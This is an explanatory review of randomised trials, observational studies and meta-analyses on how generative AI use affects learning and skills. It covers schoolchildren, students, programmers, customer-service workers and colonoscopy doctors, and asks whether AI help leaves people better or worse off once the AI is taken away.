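These trials tested people after minutes or, at most, weeks. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used up to 30 months of school records to study 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. Students chose whether and when to start using AI, so it was not a randomised trial. They reported the month they started in a survey in June 2025, by which time about 80 percent of them were using it.

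The researchers estimated the effect using a method called difference-in-differences. For students who started using AI in a given month, they measured how much exam scores had changed since the month before. They subtracted the change over the same period among students who never used AI. If the users' average fell from 100 to 80 while the non-users' stayed at 100, the estimated effect would be −20.

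The method assumes that the two groups' average scores would have changed by the same amount over time if nobody had used AI. Nobody can observe that directly, but the averages were almost identical in the ten months before the users started using it.

Six to ten months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher than expected and their monthly closed-book exam scores were 20 percent lower. Their average time per homework assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. The percentages are relative to the average score of students who had not yet started using AI.

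The effect on the entrance exams for high school and university took longer to appear. AI users scored about 7 percent lower on average, but among those who had started at least two years earlier, the estimated losses were 24 percent on the high-school exam and 18 percent on the university exam. These exams cover several years of material, so a student who started using AI a few months before the exam had learned most of it without AI. These estimates are less reliable than those for the monthly exams because students take each entrance exam only once, so there is no earlier trend to check.

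#### Students who outsourced their homework

Students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5 percent in their monthly exams, while those who used it for five hours or more lost about 30 percent. After more than five months of AI use, 81 percent of users finished their homework in under 50 minutes on average, faster than nearly all non-users. They got high homework marks and low exam marks, as one would expect if AI were doing the work.

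The remaining AI users spent as long on homework as students without AI. They got higher homework marks than those students and similar exam marks. Their earlier exam scores had been about average, so they do not seem to have been unusually strong students. But they may have had stricter parents or known more about how to learn with AI, so making everyone spend longer on homework might not remove the penalty.

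Monthly exam scores fell most among students with the highest initial scores, by 24 percent in the top third compared with 16 percent in the bottom third. This would be expected if AI replaced work that strong students could have done and learned from. Bastani and colleagues also looked for differences between kinds of student but found little or no evidence of them.

#### How far to trust the estimates

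A student who loses interest in school might stop studying and start using AI at the same time, so their exam scores would fall even if AI had no effect. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who weren't using AI ever had their average score fall by more than 20 percent within six months. Few students used AI in 2022 and 2023, so most of those who lost interest then should have been non-users. Since so few non-users had such a fall, lost interest alone is unlikely to explain the results, though it could explain part of them.

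The size of the effect is harder to accept. The effect on mathematics was 0.84 standard deviations in the Chinese schools, more than four times the roughly 0.19 in the Turkish one. Strömberg and colleagues point out that the fall of 20 percent is similar to the 17 percent in the Turkish trial, but percentages of an average are a poor basis for comparing exams, because scores are much more spread out on some exams than on others.

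Having AI do months of homework could plausibly harm learning more than using it in a single practice session. Even so, the time saved on homework was only 5 or 6 percent of students' weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the same students were also having AI do other schoolwork and perhaps learning less in class. We would need similar data from other places to know whether losses this large are typical. The losses may also be shrinking. Five months after students started using AI, the loss was about 25 percent for those observed in early 2023 and 16 percent by June 2025.

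### Lost learning, missed practice or disruption?

Liu and colleagues warn that AI use could erode people's abilities. A lower score straight after the AI is removed is consistent with that, but it could also mean that people missed out on practice, were unsettled by the sudden change or stopped trying. People who missed practice can catch up by practising, and those unsettled by the change may be fine the next day.

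#### Missed practice

People who copy answers from the AI solve fewer problems themselves. They may have done worse than the control group once the AI was taken away only because the control group got better at fractions while the copiers stayed the same.

In both of Liu's fraction experiments, one of the three final problems exactly repeated a practice problem. The control group had worked on it themselves a few minutes earlier, and anyone who got it wrong had seen the correct solution. But someone in the AI group might have pasted in the answer without looking at the problem properly.

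To tell lost ability from missed practice, a trial needs a third group that neither practises nor uses AI, perhaps doing an unrelated task. If the AI group scores the same as this group, the AI users gained nothing from practice. If it scores lower, using AI has done some further harm. A pretest as hard as the final test would also help researchers see whether people got worse.

None of the four studies had such a third group. In Liu's second experiment, people who had asked for answers scored 10 points lower on the final problems than on the pretest. This doesn't show that anyone got worse at fractions, because the pretest contained only one-step problems, while two of the three final problems had more steps.

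#### Disruption

Losing a tool in the middle of a task may hurt performance for a while even if people know the material. They have to find a pen, remember a method and get used to working more slowly. Liu and colleagues tried to allow for this by also taking away the control group's sidebar, which held three worked solutions. However, the control group had already seen those solutions, so losing them was a much smaller change than losing an assistant that answers everything.

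The Turkish trial provides a better check on whether the disruption of losing a chatbot lowers exam scores. Students with GPT Tutor lost their chatbot at the same point as students with GPT Base, but did about as well in the exam as the control group, so losing a chatbot is not enough to lower scores. This does not completely rule out disruption, because losing a chatbot that supplies answers might be more disruptive than losing one that gives hints.

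A few unscored problems between the practice and the test would give people time to adjust. Researchers could also use a longer test and see whether the gap narrows as people work through it. Liu's experiments had only three final problems, two of them harder than the third, so they can't show much about this.

#### Lower effort

The AI group skipped more problems in all three of Liu's experiments, but skipping can't explain the whole gap in problems solved. In the first experiment, the AI group's skip rate was 9 percentage points higher and its solve rate was 16 points lower. If the group had solved all of those extra skipped problems, it would still have been 7 points behind. By the same calculation, skipping leaves 3 of the 6 points unexplained in the second experiment and 6 of the 13 in the third.

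The AI group also correctly answered a smaller share of the problems they attempted, about 71 against 82 percent in the first experiment, 79 against 83 in the second and 83 against 90 in the third. They may have lacked the knowledge, or they may have lost patience and typed in careless answers instead of skipping.

Some of the difference in persistence could also come from the instructions each group received. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues strongly encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time. They encouraged the AI group to use the AI but did not give them this advice. In the third experiment, they again advised only the control group to take their time.

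Paying a random half of each group for correct answers in the final test would help separate effort from knowledge. Low effort is a less convincing explanation in the Turkish trial, where the exam counted towards grades, and even less convincing for the Chinese entrance exams, which determine which high schools and universities students can attend.

#### Testing again later

A delayed test would help separate missed learning from disruption and impatience, which should mostly pass within a day or so. Access to AI can also improve unaided performance. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students with access did better on unaided tests, and a smaller gain persisted a week later.

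The Turkish exam can't show how long the penalty lasted, but the trial's design makes missed practice the most likely cause. The exam counted toward grades, and GPT Tutor's users also lost their chatbot but didn't do clearly worse. The Chinese exams took place over months and years, long after any brief disruption would have passed, but without random assignment they can't fully separate the effect of AI from differences between the students who used it and those who didn't. Liu's experiments were randomized, but they ended after the third unaided problem, so it is unknown whether the participants would still have been behind the next morning.

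## When did AI help leave learners better off without it?

In several randomised trials, people who practised with AI later did better unaided than people who had never had it. Other trials found no clear difference. Some of the gains came from software designed for teaching, but in one of the best-documented trials, students used ordinary ChatGPT however they liked.

### Learning a new topic with ordinary ChatGPT

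Contractor and Reyes ran that trial in spring 2025 at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. Everyone received a short introductory text. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of two computer labs. Students in the first lab could use any generative AI and had ChatGPT (running OpenAI's GPT-4o) open in a browser tab. Students in the second could not use AI but had Google, Wikipedia and the college library's website.

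Both groups then answered five multiple-choice questions without aids. About a week later they returned to answer ten new questions and write a second essay on the same topic, again without aids. Nobody had told them that the second session would include more tests, and only 5 percent reported looking anything up in between.

On the first test, the control group answered 56.3 percent of the questions correctly, and the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, the control group scored 49.5 percent, and the AI group scored 5.1 points higher. Both gains equal 0.27 standard deviations, even though the second is smaller in points, because scores varied less on the longer second test. The gain after a week is statistically significant, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.50 standard deviations, so the true effect could be very small.

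Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain. Based on what supervisors saw and students admitted, about 5 percent of the control group broke the rules, and access to AI raised that share by 12.6 percentage points. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the extra violations could account for about a third of the gain on the first test. They report these violations only on that test, so the delayed test is better evidence of learning.

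The rest of the gain probably came from how students spent their time. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, but the AI group spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Drafting did not prepare students for the multiple-choice questions, so having ChatGPT do some of it left them more time to learn the facts the questions covered.

Students working at home might use the time saved by AI differently. Contractor and Reyes point out that participants in their lab had little else to do, whereas many students use AI to finish sooner. The Chinese students in Strömberg and colleagues' study did finish their homework sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), based on millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform, also links generative AI to less time spent on mathematics problems and less knowledge gained from them. Neither study randomised access to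 AI, but both suggest that learning more per hour does not necessarily mean learning more overall.

The Middlebury students who had used AI also judged its effect fairly well, unlike those in the Turkish mathematics trial. After the second test, they guessed on average that it had raised their score by 3.8 percentage points, close to the measured 5.1. Students in the control group guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25.2 points.

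The gain was close to zero for the quarter of students with the lowest college grades or admissions-test scores and larger for most of the others, although these subgroups are small. Even the weakest students at this college were probably stronger than average, so the trial provides little evidence about people who struggle to follow an explanation.

### Asking for explanations or for finished text

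The essays are harder to interpret than the tests. Several human graders and an AI model scored each one from 0 to 10, and Contractor and Reyes averaged the two kinds of score. Essays written with AI available were 0.25 points better overall, a difference that chance could easily explain. (In a March 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes had reported that graders rated these essays higher, so the result seems to depend on choices made in the analysis.)

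A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, students who had previously had AI scored 0.41 points higher on both writing style and relevance to the question. Both differences were statistically significant, but the 0.31-point difference in overall quality was not. Taken alone, the scores given by humans showed a significant gain only in style, while the scores given by AI showed one only in accuracy. With five aspects of quality to compare, one or two could reach significance by chance.

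Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort students' ChatGPT conversations to see whether the type of use mattered. About half of the users only worked with the chatbot, for instance by asking it to explain a concept or comment on their draft. About a third only had it do the work for them, usually by writing essay text. This table compares each kind of user with the whole control group, in standard deviations. Students who used it both ways appear in both columns.

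| Outcome | Had text written | Asked for explanations or feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First essay, AI available | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Second essay, a week later, no AI | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| First test, no AI | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Second test, a week later, no AI | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Students who had ChatGPT write text for them produced much better essays while they could use it, but that advantage disappeared without it. Students who asked it for explanations gained little on the first essay but seem to have done somewhat better on the second.

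These differences are correlations. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or diligent. They also spent longer on the task. The differences are also uncertain, since only the 0.54 and the 0.44 are significant at the 5 percent level, and the 0.10 gap between the two groups on the delayed test is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. The trial establishes that offering ChatGPT raised test scores, but not that asking for explanations was the reason.

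Even the students who had AI write text for them did no worse than the control group a week later. One explanation is that writing a single essay in half an hour probably does not make an undergraduate a noticeably better writer, so students who skipped that practice lost little.

### Better programs, same understanding

Programming is a closer parallel to the mathematics trials because a chatbot can produce a complete solution. Bassner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned introductory-programming students at the Technical University of Munich to do a 90-minute Java exercise with ordinary ChatGPT, with an AI tutor called Iris that gave hints but withheld full solutions, or with ordinary web resources and no AI. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) reports that both AI groups scored significantly higher on the exercise than the group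 without AI, but showed no greater understanding of the concepts or ability to read code.

Contractor and Reyes found that, on the unaided test, students who had used Iris did 0.07 standard deviations worse than the control group and those who had used ChatGPT did 0.01 worse. Neither difference is reliably distinguishable from zero. Like the Turkish trial, this one found a gain in assisted performance, but it found no reliable loss of learning. It also found no benefit from hints, although Iris, unlike ChatGPT, increased students' motivation.

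Test scores showed that the ChatGPT group learned about as much as the others, although the Technical University of Munich describes unrestricted AI as a "comfort trap" that hides weaker engagement and less learning. Bassner and colleagues randomised 452 students but analysed only 275. If different kinds of student dropped out of each group, the groups were no longer comparable.

Two other programming studies in Contractor and Reyes's review had broadly similar results. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 children aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions. Children with an AI code generator did better during training than those without it, by 1.67 standard deviations. The two groups did about the same on an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later, the AI group was 0.41 standard deviations ahead at modifying code, though the evidence for that difference was marginal.

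Lehmann and colleagues (2025) ran two laboratory experiments in which German university students learned Python with or without ChatGPT and then took an unaided coding test. The ChatGPT groups scored 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. An unintended restriction prevented students in the first experiment from copying and pasting, which may have made them read the code they were using.

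### Tutors and lessons built around AI

Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor designed for an undergraduate physics course. In their crossover trial, each student learned some material with the tutor and some without it, which reduces the effect of differences between students. According to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), students showed larger gains immediately after working with the tutor than after active-learning classes, in which they take part instead of just listening to a lecture.

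Active learning is a demanding comparison, which makes the result more impressive, but the two lessons differed in more than the use of AI. A carefully prepared lesson that students work through individually might beat a class session even without a language model. The gains were also immediate, so they do not show how much students would have remembered a week later.

Some trials compare AI with human tutors instead. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi studied 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, drafted messages to pupils, and expert tutors could revise each one before sending it. The tutors approved 76.4 percent of the drafts with almost no changes. Pupils who received these messages did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. Because the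 comparison is with human tutoring, a finding of "no difference" means that supervised AI was about as good as a tutor, not that it taught nothing.

Other trials in Contractor and Reyes's review had control groups with neither AI nor a human tutor. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) asked 334 university students in Berlin to study extracts from an economics textbook. Those who could question an AI tutor based on the text scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam than those with the textbook alone. A third group got the tutor only after reading alone for ten minutes, and its gain of 0.13 standard deviations was not statistically significant. This trial therefore showed no visible advantage from making people work alone first, which is an obvious way to preserve effort.

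Two larger trials in schools also found gains:

- In Sierra Leone, the LearnLM Team (2026) randomised 48 mathematics classes with 1,763 pupils. Half of the weekly lessons in the AI classes used Guided Learning, a teaching feature of Google's Gemini. After eight weeks, those classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an unaided test.
- In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied 759 secondary students, some of whom practised English with a chatbot in after-school sessions led by teachers. They scored 0.24 higher on an English test and 0.21 higher on the school's regular end-of-term exam. Some of that gain may come from the extra teaching.

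Dai and colleagues (2025) found smaller effects when they gave Chinese tenth-grade students AI feedback on physics homework for five weeks. The effects on the end-of-term exam ranged from 0.03 to 0.21 standard deviations, and none were significant.

Results with ordinary chatbots in medical education are mixed too. Gan and colleagues (2024) found that medical students who spent a week revising orthopaedics with ChatGPT scored 0.40 higher on an unaided exam than those who used conventional internet resources. Ba, Zhang and Yi (2024) found no difference between two groups of medical interns, but both scored near the maximum, leaving little room for either to do better.

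### What the published averages measure

Some of the best-known meta-analyses don't settle the disagreement because they mix assisted performance with retained learning. Deng and colleagues (2025) combined 62 studies and reported that ChatGPT raised academic performance by 0.70 standard deviations. Wang and Fan (2025) combined 51 and reported 0.87. Taken at face value, these effects are larger than those of software built specifically to tutor students.

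In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) went back to the studies behind both figures and found that some had let the ChatGPT group use it in the final test. Using ChatGPT in an exam may well raise a student's score, but that score measures assisted performance.

Lawson and colleagues also checked whether the two groups in each study had similar teaching methods, similar practice for the test and the same amount of time. In studies where ChatGPT appeared to help, the groups often differed in at least one of these ways, and important details were often missing. If one group solves problems with ChatGPT and the other has no help, a difference between them could come from having any kind of help.

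Wang and Fan also chose papers carelessly. Of the 20 papers in their review but not in the other review, Lawson and colleagues had to discard four: a duplicate, a retracted paper, one that did not compare an AI group with a control group, and one that was itself a meta-analysis. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's review in April 2026 because of discrepancies in it.

Other recent averages are also positive. Doo and Park (2026), in *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement*, found an average effect of 0.57 across 22 publications. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of mathematics learning, found an average effect of 0.50, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.72. These averages measure retained learning only to the extent that learners took the underlying tests without AI.

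#### What remains when only unaided tests count

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, separated the two kinds of test for programming. They found ten studies of learning, with 1,069 participants. This table shows the average effects in standard deviations.

| Was AI allowed in the exam? | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
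|---|---|---|
| All studies together | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |
| Yes, for the AI group | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
| No | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |

The second row estimates the assisted effect, and the third estimates the retained effect. The overall figure of 0.14 averages the two, so it estimates neither. Of the study features Maier and colleagues examined, only the exam rule explained a significant part of the variation in results.

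The estimated effect on retained learning, −0.06, is compatible with a moderate loss or a moderate gain. Only four of the ten studies were true experiments. No study randomised the exam rule, so other differences between the studies may have widened the gap between 0.76 and −0.06.

Contractor and Reyes averaged results across several subjects and set stricter conditions. They accepted only randomised trials with students, an unaided test and a control group that had neither AI nor a special substitute such as a human tutor. The thirteen trials that qualified, together with their own, showed an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations.

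This is probably the most useful average available, but it may be too favourable. It includes only students, so it leaves out the three online experiments in which Liu and colleagues found penalties. It also omits the trial by Li, Liu and Ye, which found a penalty too. It counts several results from the same people as separate estimates. One of these is from the first essay in Contractor and Reyes's own study, which students wrote with AI. Removing it would hardly change the average because its effect was about 0.17.

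The spread of the results matters more than their average of 0.18. Estimates from the 13 trials range from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.86, so a teacher can predict little from the average about how a particular tool will work in a particular class.

### Why some trials found gains and others penalties

Five features might explain why the trials' results differ. The trials also differ in subject, age group and AI model, so comparing two of them gives much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison within one.

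| Feature | Trials with gains or no clear difference | Trials with penalties | Randomised within a trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool design | Ordinary chatbots and purpose-built tutors | Chatbots that gave complete answers | Yes, in several |
| How people used the tool | Often for explanations | Mostly for answers, where known | Only indirectly |
| What the control group had | Textbooks, web resources or lessons | Textbooks, a search engine or very little | No |
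| Test delay | From none to a week, or the end of a school programme | Often none | No |
| Similarity of test to practice | Sometimes a different kind of task | Usually the same kind of problem | No |

**Tool design** has the strongest evidence because several trials randomised it. Giving hints instead of answers removed most of the learning loss in the Turkish trial and turned a loss into a gain in the trial by Li, Liu and Ye, but Bassner and colleagues found no difference in learning between hints and unrestricted ChatGPT. Tools that withhold answers can therefore prevent harm to learning, though unrestricted ChatGPT doesn't always cause it.

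How people used the tool could explain that inconsistency. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, 57 percent of the students who were allowed AI asked ChatGPT to explain something and 31 percent asked it to draft text. In the Turkish trial and Liu's second experiment, people most often asked for the answer. But people in all three trials chose what to ask, so the type of use may not have caused the difference in results.

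Hou and colleagues (2026) came closer to directly testing the effect of how students use AI, because they assigned students to groups at random. In their trial, 95 undergraduates revised construction engineering with an AI assistant, with the same assistant plus a structured method for writing prompts, or with lecture slides only. According to Contractor and Reyes, students with the prompting method scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the slides group on an unaided test, while those with the assistant alone scored 0.09 higher. With about 30 students in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain.

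Trials with **similar control groups** reached different results. The control groups in Turkey and Berlin both worked from textbooks, yet plain GPT-4 led to a penalty in Turkey and a textbook-based tutor led to a gain in Berlin. Among trials whose control groups could search the web, Li, Liu and Ye found a penalty for standard ChatGPT, Bassner and colleagues found no difference, and Contractor and Reyes found a gain.

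**Test delay** doesn't distinguish these trials either, since tests soon after practice have shown gains, losses and no difference. The gain at Middlebury was still there after a week, which suggests that the chatbot's explanations didn't work like rereading, whose benefit fades within days. Few trials have tested the same people twice, so it's possible that some immediate gains and penalties fade.

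**Similarity of test to practice** fits the results better, especially when combined with how people used the tool. In the Turkish trial and Liu's experiments, people practised the same kind of problem they were later tested on, so those who copied answers missed practice at the skill the test measured. At Middlebury, students practised by reading and writing an essay, then answered factual questions. At Munich, they wrote a program, then answered questions about concepts and code. Students who let ChatGPT do the writing or coding may not have missed much preparation for those tests.

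This explanation has exceptions. In Lehmann's study, students practised coding and then took a coding test, and those with ChatGPT did not do worse. In Sierra Leone, pupils who practised mathematics with Guided Learning did better on a mathematics test, though that AI tool is meant to teach rather than supply answers. Using AI to practise the kind of task that is later tested may therefore be harmful only when people let the AI do the task for them. Testing that idea would require a trial that randomly varies both the help people get and the kind of test they take.

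## Do the findings hold for practical and professional skills?

Students do exercises to learn, but people at work usually need a finished result and may not care whether they learn from producing it. A programmer who gets working code from a chatbot may never need to understand it unless it breaks. Fewer studies have tested what people at work can do after they lose access to the AI, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they measure different kinds of change.

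### Failing to learn a skill and losing one

Suppose an expert's unaided score on a task falls from 80 out of 100 to 70 after a few months of using AI (the figures are invented). The expert has lost part of a skill, whereas a novice with a learning penalty has lost nothing but has improved less than they would have without AI. AI might also help novices learn faster.

A control group is enough to show whether AI changed how much novices learned. To find out whether experts have lost skill, researchers need to know how well the same experts did before they used AI. They also need to compare them with experts who never used AI, because scores can fall for other reasons, such as harder cases.

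Never learning a skill may also have different consequences from falling out of practice. A novice who never learned to do a task can't do it when the AI is unavailable. An expert who is out of practice may recover quickly, if Bjork and Bjork are right that people relearn a well-learned skill faster than they first learned it.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI slows down learning on the job. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant on two tasks using Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something, such as a file to download.

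For the first task, participants wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. For the second, they wrote code to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes. The AI group also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions. Shen and Tamkin paid everyone the same fee and told them to work as fast as they could.

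Both groups then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested them on finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, but not on writing code. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the control group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin and ran the fellowship that supported Shen. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.

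The programmers who used AI scored about a quarter lower than the control group, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. In the Turkish mathematics trial, the AI group scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower. But the programming trial had only 26 people in each group, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

The AI group gained little in return. They finished in about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The average may understate the benefit, because four people in the control group ran out of time on the second task, while everyone in the AI group finished it.

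In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster. But the control group struggled with ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin gave everyone syntax hints in the main trial. Some of the time saved in the pilot probably came from avoiding syntax problems that a short reference sheet could also have solved.

#### Learning from errors

The largest gap between the groups was on questions about finding errors in code. During the tasks, the median participant in the AI group ran into one error, compared with three in the control group. Some errors, such as calling a function without telling the program to wait for its result, came from misunderstanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned from fixing these errors themselves.

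That is plausible and resembles the benefit of desirable difficulties. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned the comparison between question types and did not randomise how many errors people encountered.

The control group had a higher average score than the AI group at every level of coding experience. The participants already knew how to program but were new to Trio. More than half of each group had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior.

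#### How people used the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant. This table shows how long each kind of user took and how well they did on the quiz.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
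| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked one or two questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent on the quiz, close to the control group's score. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. Relying heavily on the assistant did not always save time. People who had the AI write everything finished fastest, but those who kept asking it to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest on the quiz.

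These groups are very small, and the programmers chose how to use the AI. As in Liu's experiments, people who relied on it less may have been more skilled to begin with. Anthropic cautions that the analysis does not establish what caused the differences in scores.

Asking for some explanations was not enough to prevent the average penalty. Of the 25 people in the AI group with recordings, 21 asked for an explanation at least once and 16 asked for code. At Middlebury, where many students also asked for explanations, access to AI raised scores. One difference is that the Middlebury students answered factual questions, whereas finding errors in code takes practice, which people can miss when they use an assistant.

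The programmers who used AI noticed that they had learned less, unlike the Turkish students who used the plain chatbot. The AI group rated their own learning lower than the control group did, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or that they wished they had read the code more carefully.

#### From a one-hour trial to a job

The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so the trial cannot show whether the gap would last. The participants also had no further use for Trio. Someone who needed it every day might later learn what they had missed, or might keep asking the AI and never learn it.

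Programmers now often use coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct code with little human involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from using these agents. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

Developers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that when they programmed with AI, they read less documentation, spent less time stepping through code to see what it did and learned fewer new languages. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as without AI. These self-reports don't measure skill, but they suggest that AI reduces some activities that programmers learn from.

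Adults who are paid for a result may also use AI when a trial forbids it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, as did about 25 percent in the second pilot, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then recruited from another platform and checked screen recordings for AI use. Without such checks, a trial could underestimate both how much AI helps people and how much learning they lose by using it.

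Some workplace studies have found that people neither gained nor lost skills from using AI. Shen and Tamkin describe one by Wu and colleagues, in which AI improved people's emails and performance reviews but not the work they did alone afterwards. In another, Wiles and colleagues, who compared the AI to an "exoskeleton", found that consultants without technical training did better at data science with AI but lost this advantage when they could no longer use it.

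### Customer-service workers during outages

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found signs that AI can speed up learning on the job. They studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them a tool built on an OpenAI GPT model. The tool suggested replies based on past conversations, especially those of the company's best workers.

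With the tool, workers resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more. New workers who had the tool did as well after two months as others did after more than six. But they still had the tool at that point, so their faster progress could reflect its suggestions more than anything they had learned. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the term "learning curve" for this reason.

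To separate retained learning from assisted performance, the researchers looked at outages, when technical faults stopped the tool from making suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the normal 30 to 40 percent to nearly 100 percent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers' chats during major outages of the tool with chats from before they had it. One month after getting the tool, workers were hardly any faster during an outage than before they had it. After three months, they were faster even without its help. Workers who had followed its suggestions closely in their first month sped up during outages, but those who had mostly ignored them did not.

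#### What an outage can and cannot identify

An outage takes the AI away from people who did not choose to give it up. This avoids the bias in comparing people who use a tool with people who have stopped, who may have stopped because they no longer need it. An outage also lets researchers measure how people perform with real customers instead of on quiz questions.

But the outages were rare and did not happen at random. The estimates are noisy but suggest that chats became 15 to 25 percent shorter during outages, compared with 10 to 15 percent when the tool was working. Customers may have brought different kinds of problems during outages, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note, and this is a more likely explanation than people working faster without the tool than with it.

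An easier mix of problems should also have made people faster in their first month, so the growth in the speed-up over three months is better evidence of learning than its overall size. It is not conclusive, because the estimates for different months may come from different outages and different workers. People also improve with ordinary experience, so the outage comparison must adjust for time in the job to show that AI speeds up learning, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did in their main analysis.

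Three other problems would remain even with many more outages:

- The researchers knew how long each chat lasted but not whether it solved the customer's problem. A worker who gave up sooner would also have shorter chats.
- Some workers kept receiving suggestions while others lost them, so some chats during outages may have been assisted.
- An outage of a few hours shows what people can do straight after losing the tool, not what they would remember a month later.

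The result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence of learning than a randomised test without the tool would provide. If the workers did learn, one reason may be that they still did much of the work themselves. They followed only about 38 percent of the tool's suggestions on average, wrote many of their own replies and saw how customers responded. They also had similar conversations many times a day. The programmers who had AI write all their code got much less practice at the skill they were later tested on.

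### Doctors looking for polyps

The most direct evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for polyps in the bowel. Polyps are growths that sometimes turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software marks possible polyps on the video during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had started using such software. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 examinations after. The fall was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence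 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A fall of this size could matter to patients, because missed adenomas can keep growing. But the study was observational, so AI may not have caused the fall. The patients could have differed between the two periods, or detection could have fallen for seasonal or other reasons. A comparison group of similar doctors who never received the software would have helped rule out these explanations, but the study didn't have one.

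Another possible explanation is how doctors chose when to use AI after the software arrived. If they tended to use it for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer in the remaining patients even if their skill had not changed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences and still found lower detection after exposure to AI, but they could only adjust for what they had recorded.

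#### A Norwegian trial that took the software away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used detection software. Seven were inexperienced (100 to 1,000 colonoscopies performed) and six had performed more. This table shows the percentage of 5,013 examinations in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

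| Phase | Inexperienced doctors | Experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| While using it | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After its removal | 36.3% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps with the software. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The three inexperienced doctors who had found polyps least often at the start performed few examinations in the last phase, which raised their group's average. When Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had performed each examination, the group's apparent remaining gain almost disappeared.

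This is some evidence against lasting skill loss, but it does not clearly contradict the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall of roughly 5 percentage points, almost as large as the one in Poland. They had also gained nothing from the software while using it, so they may have had little reason to rely on it.

The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. A doctor used to a marker that points out polyps might search less carefully for a few weeks without it, then search as carefully as before.

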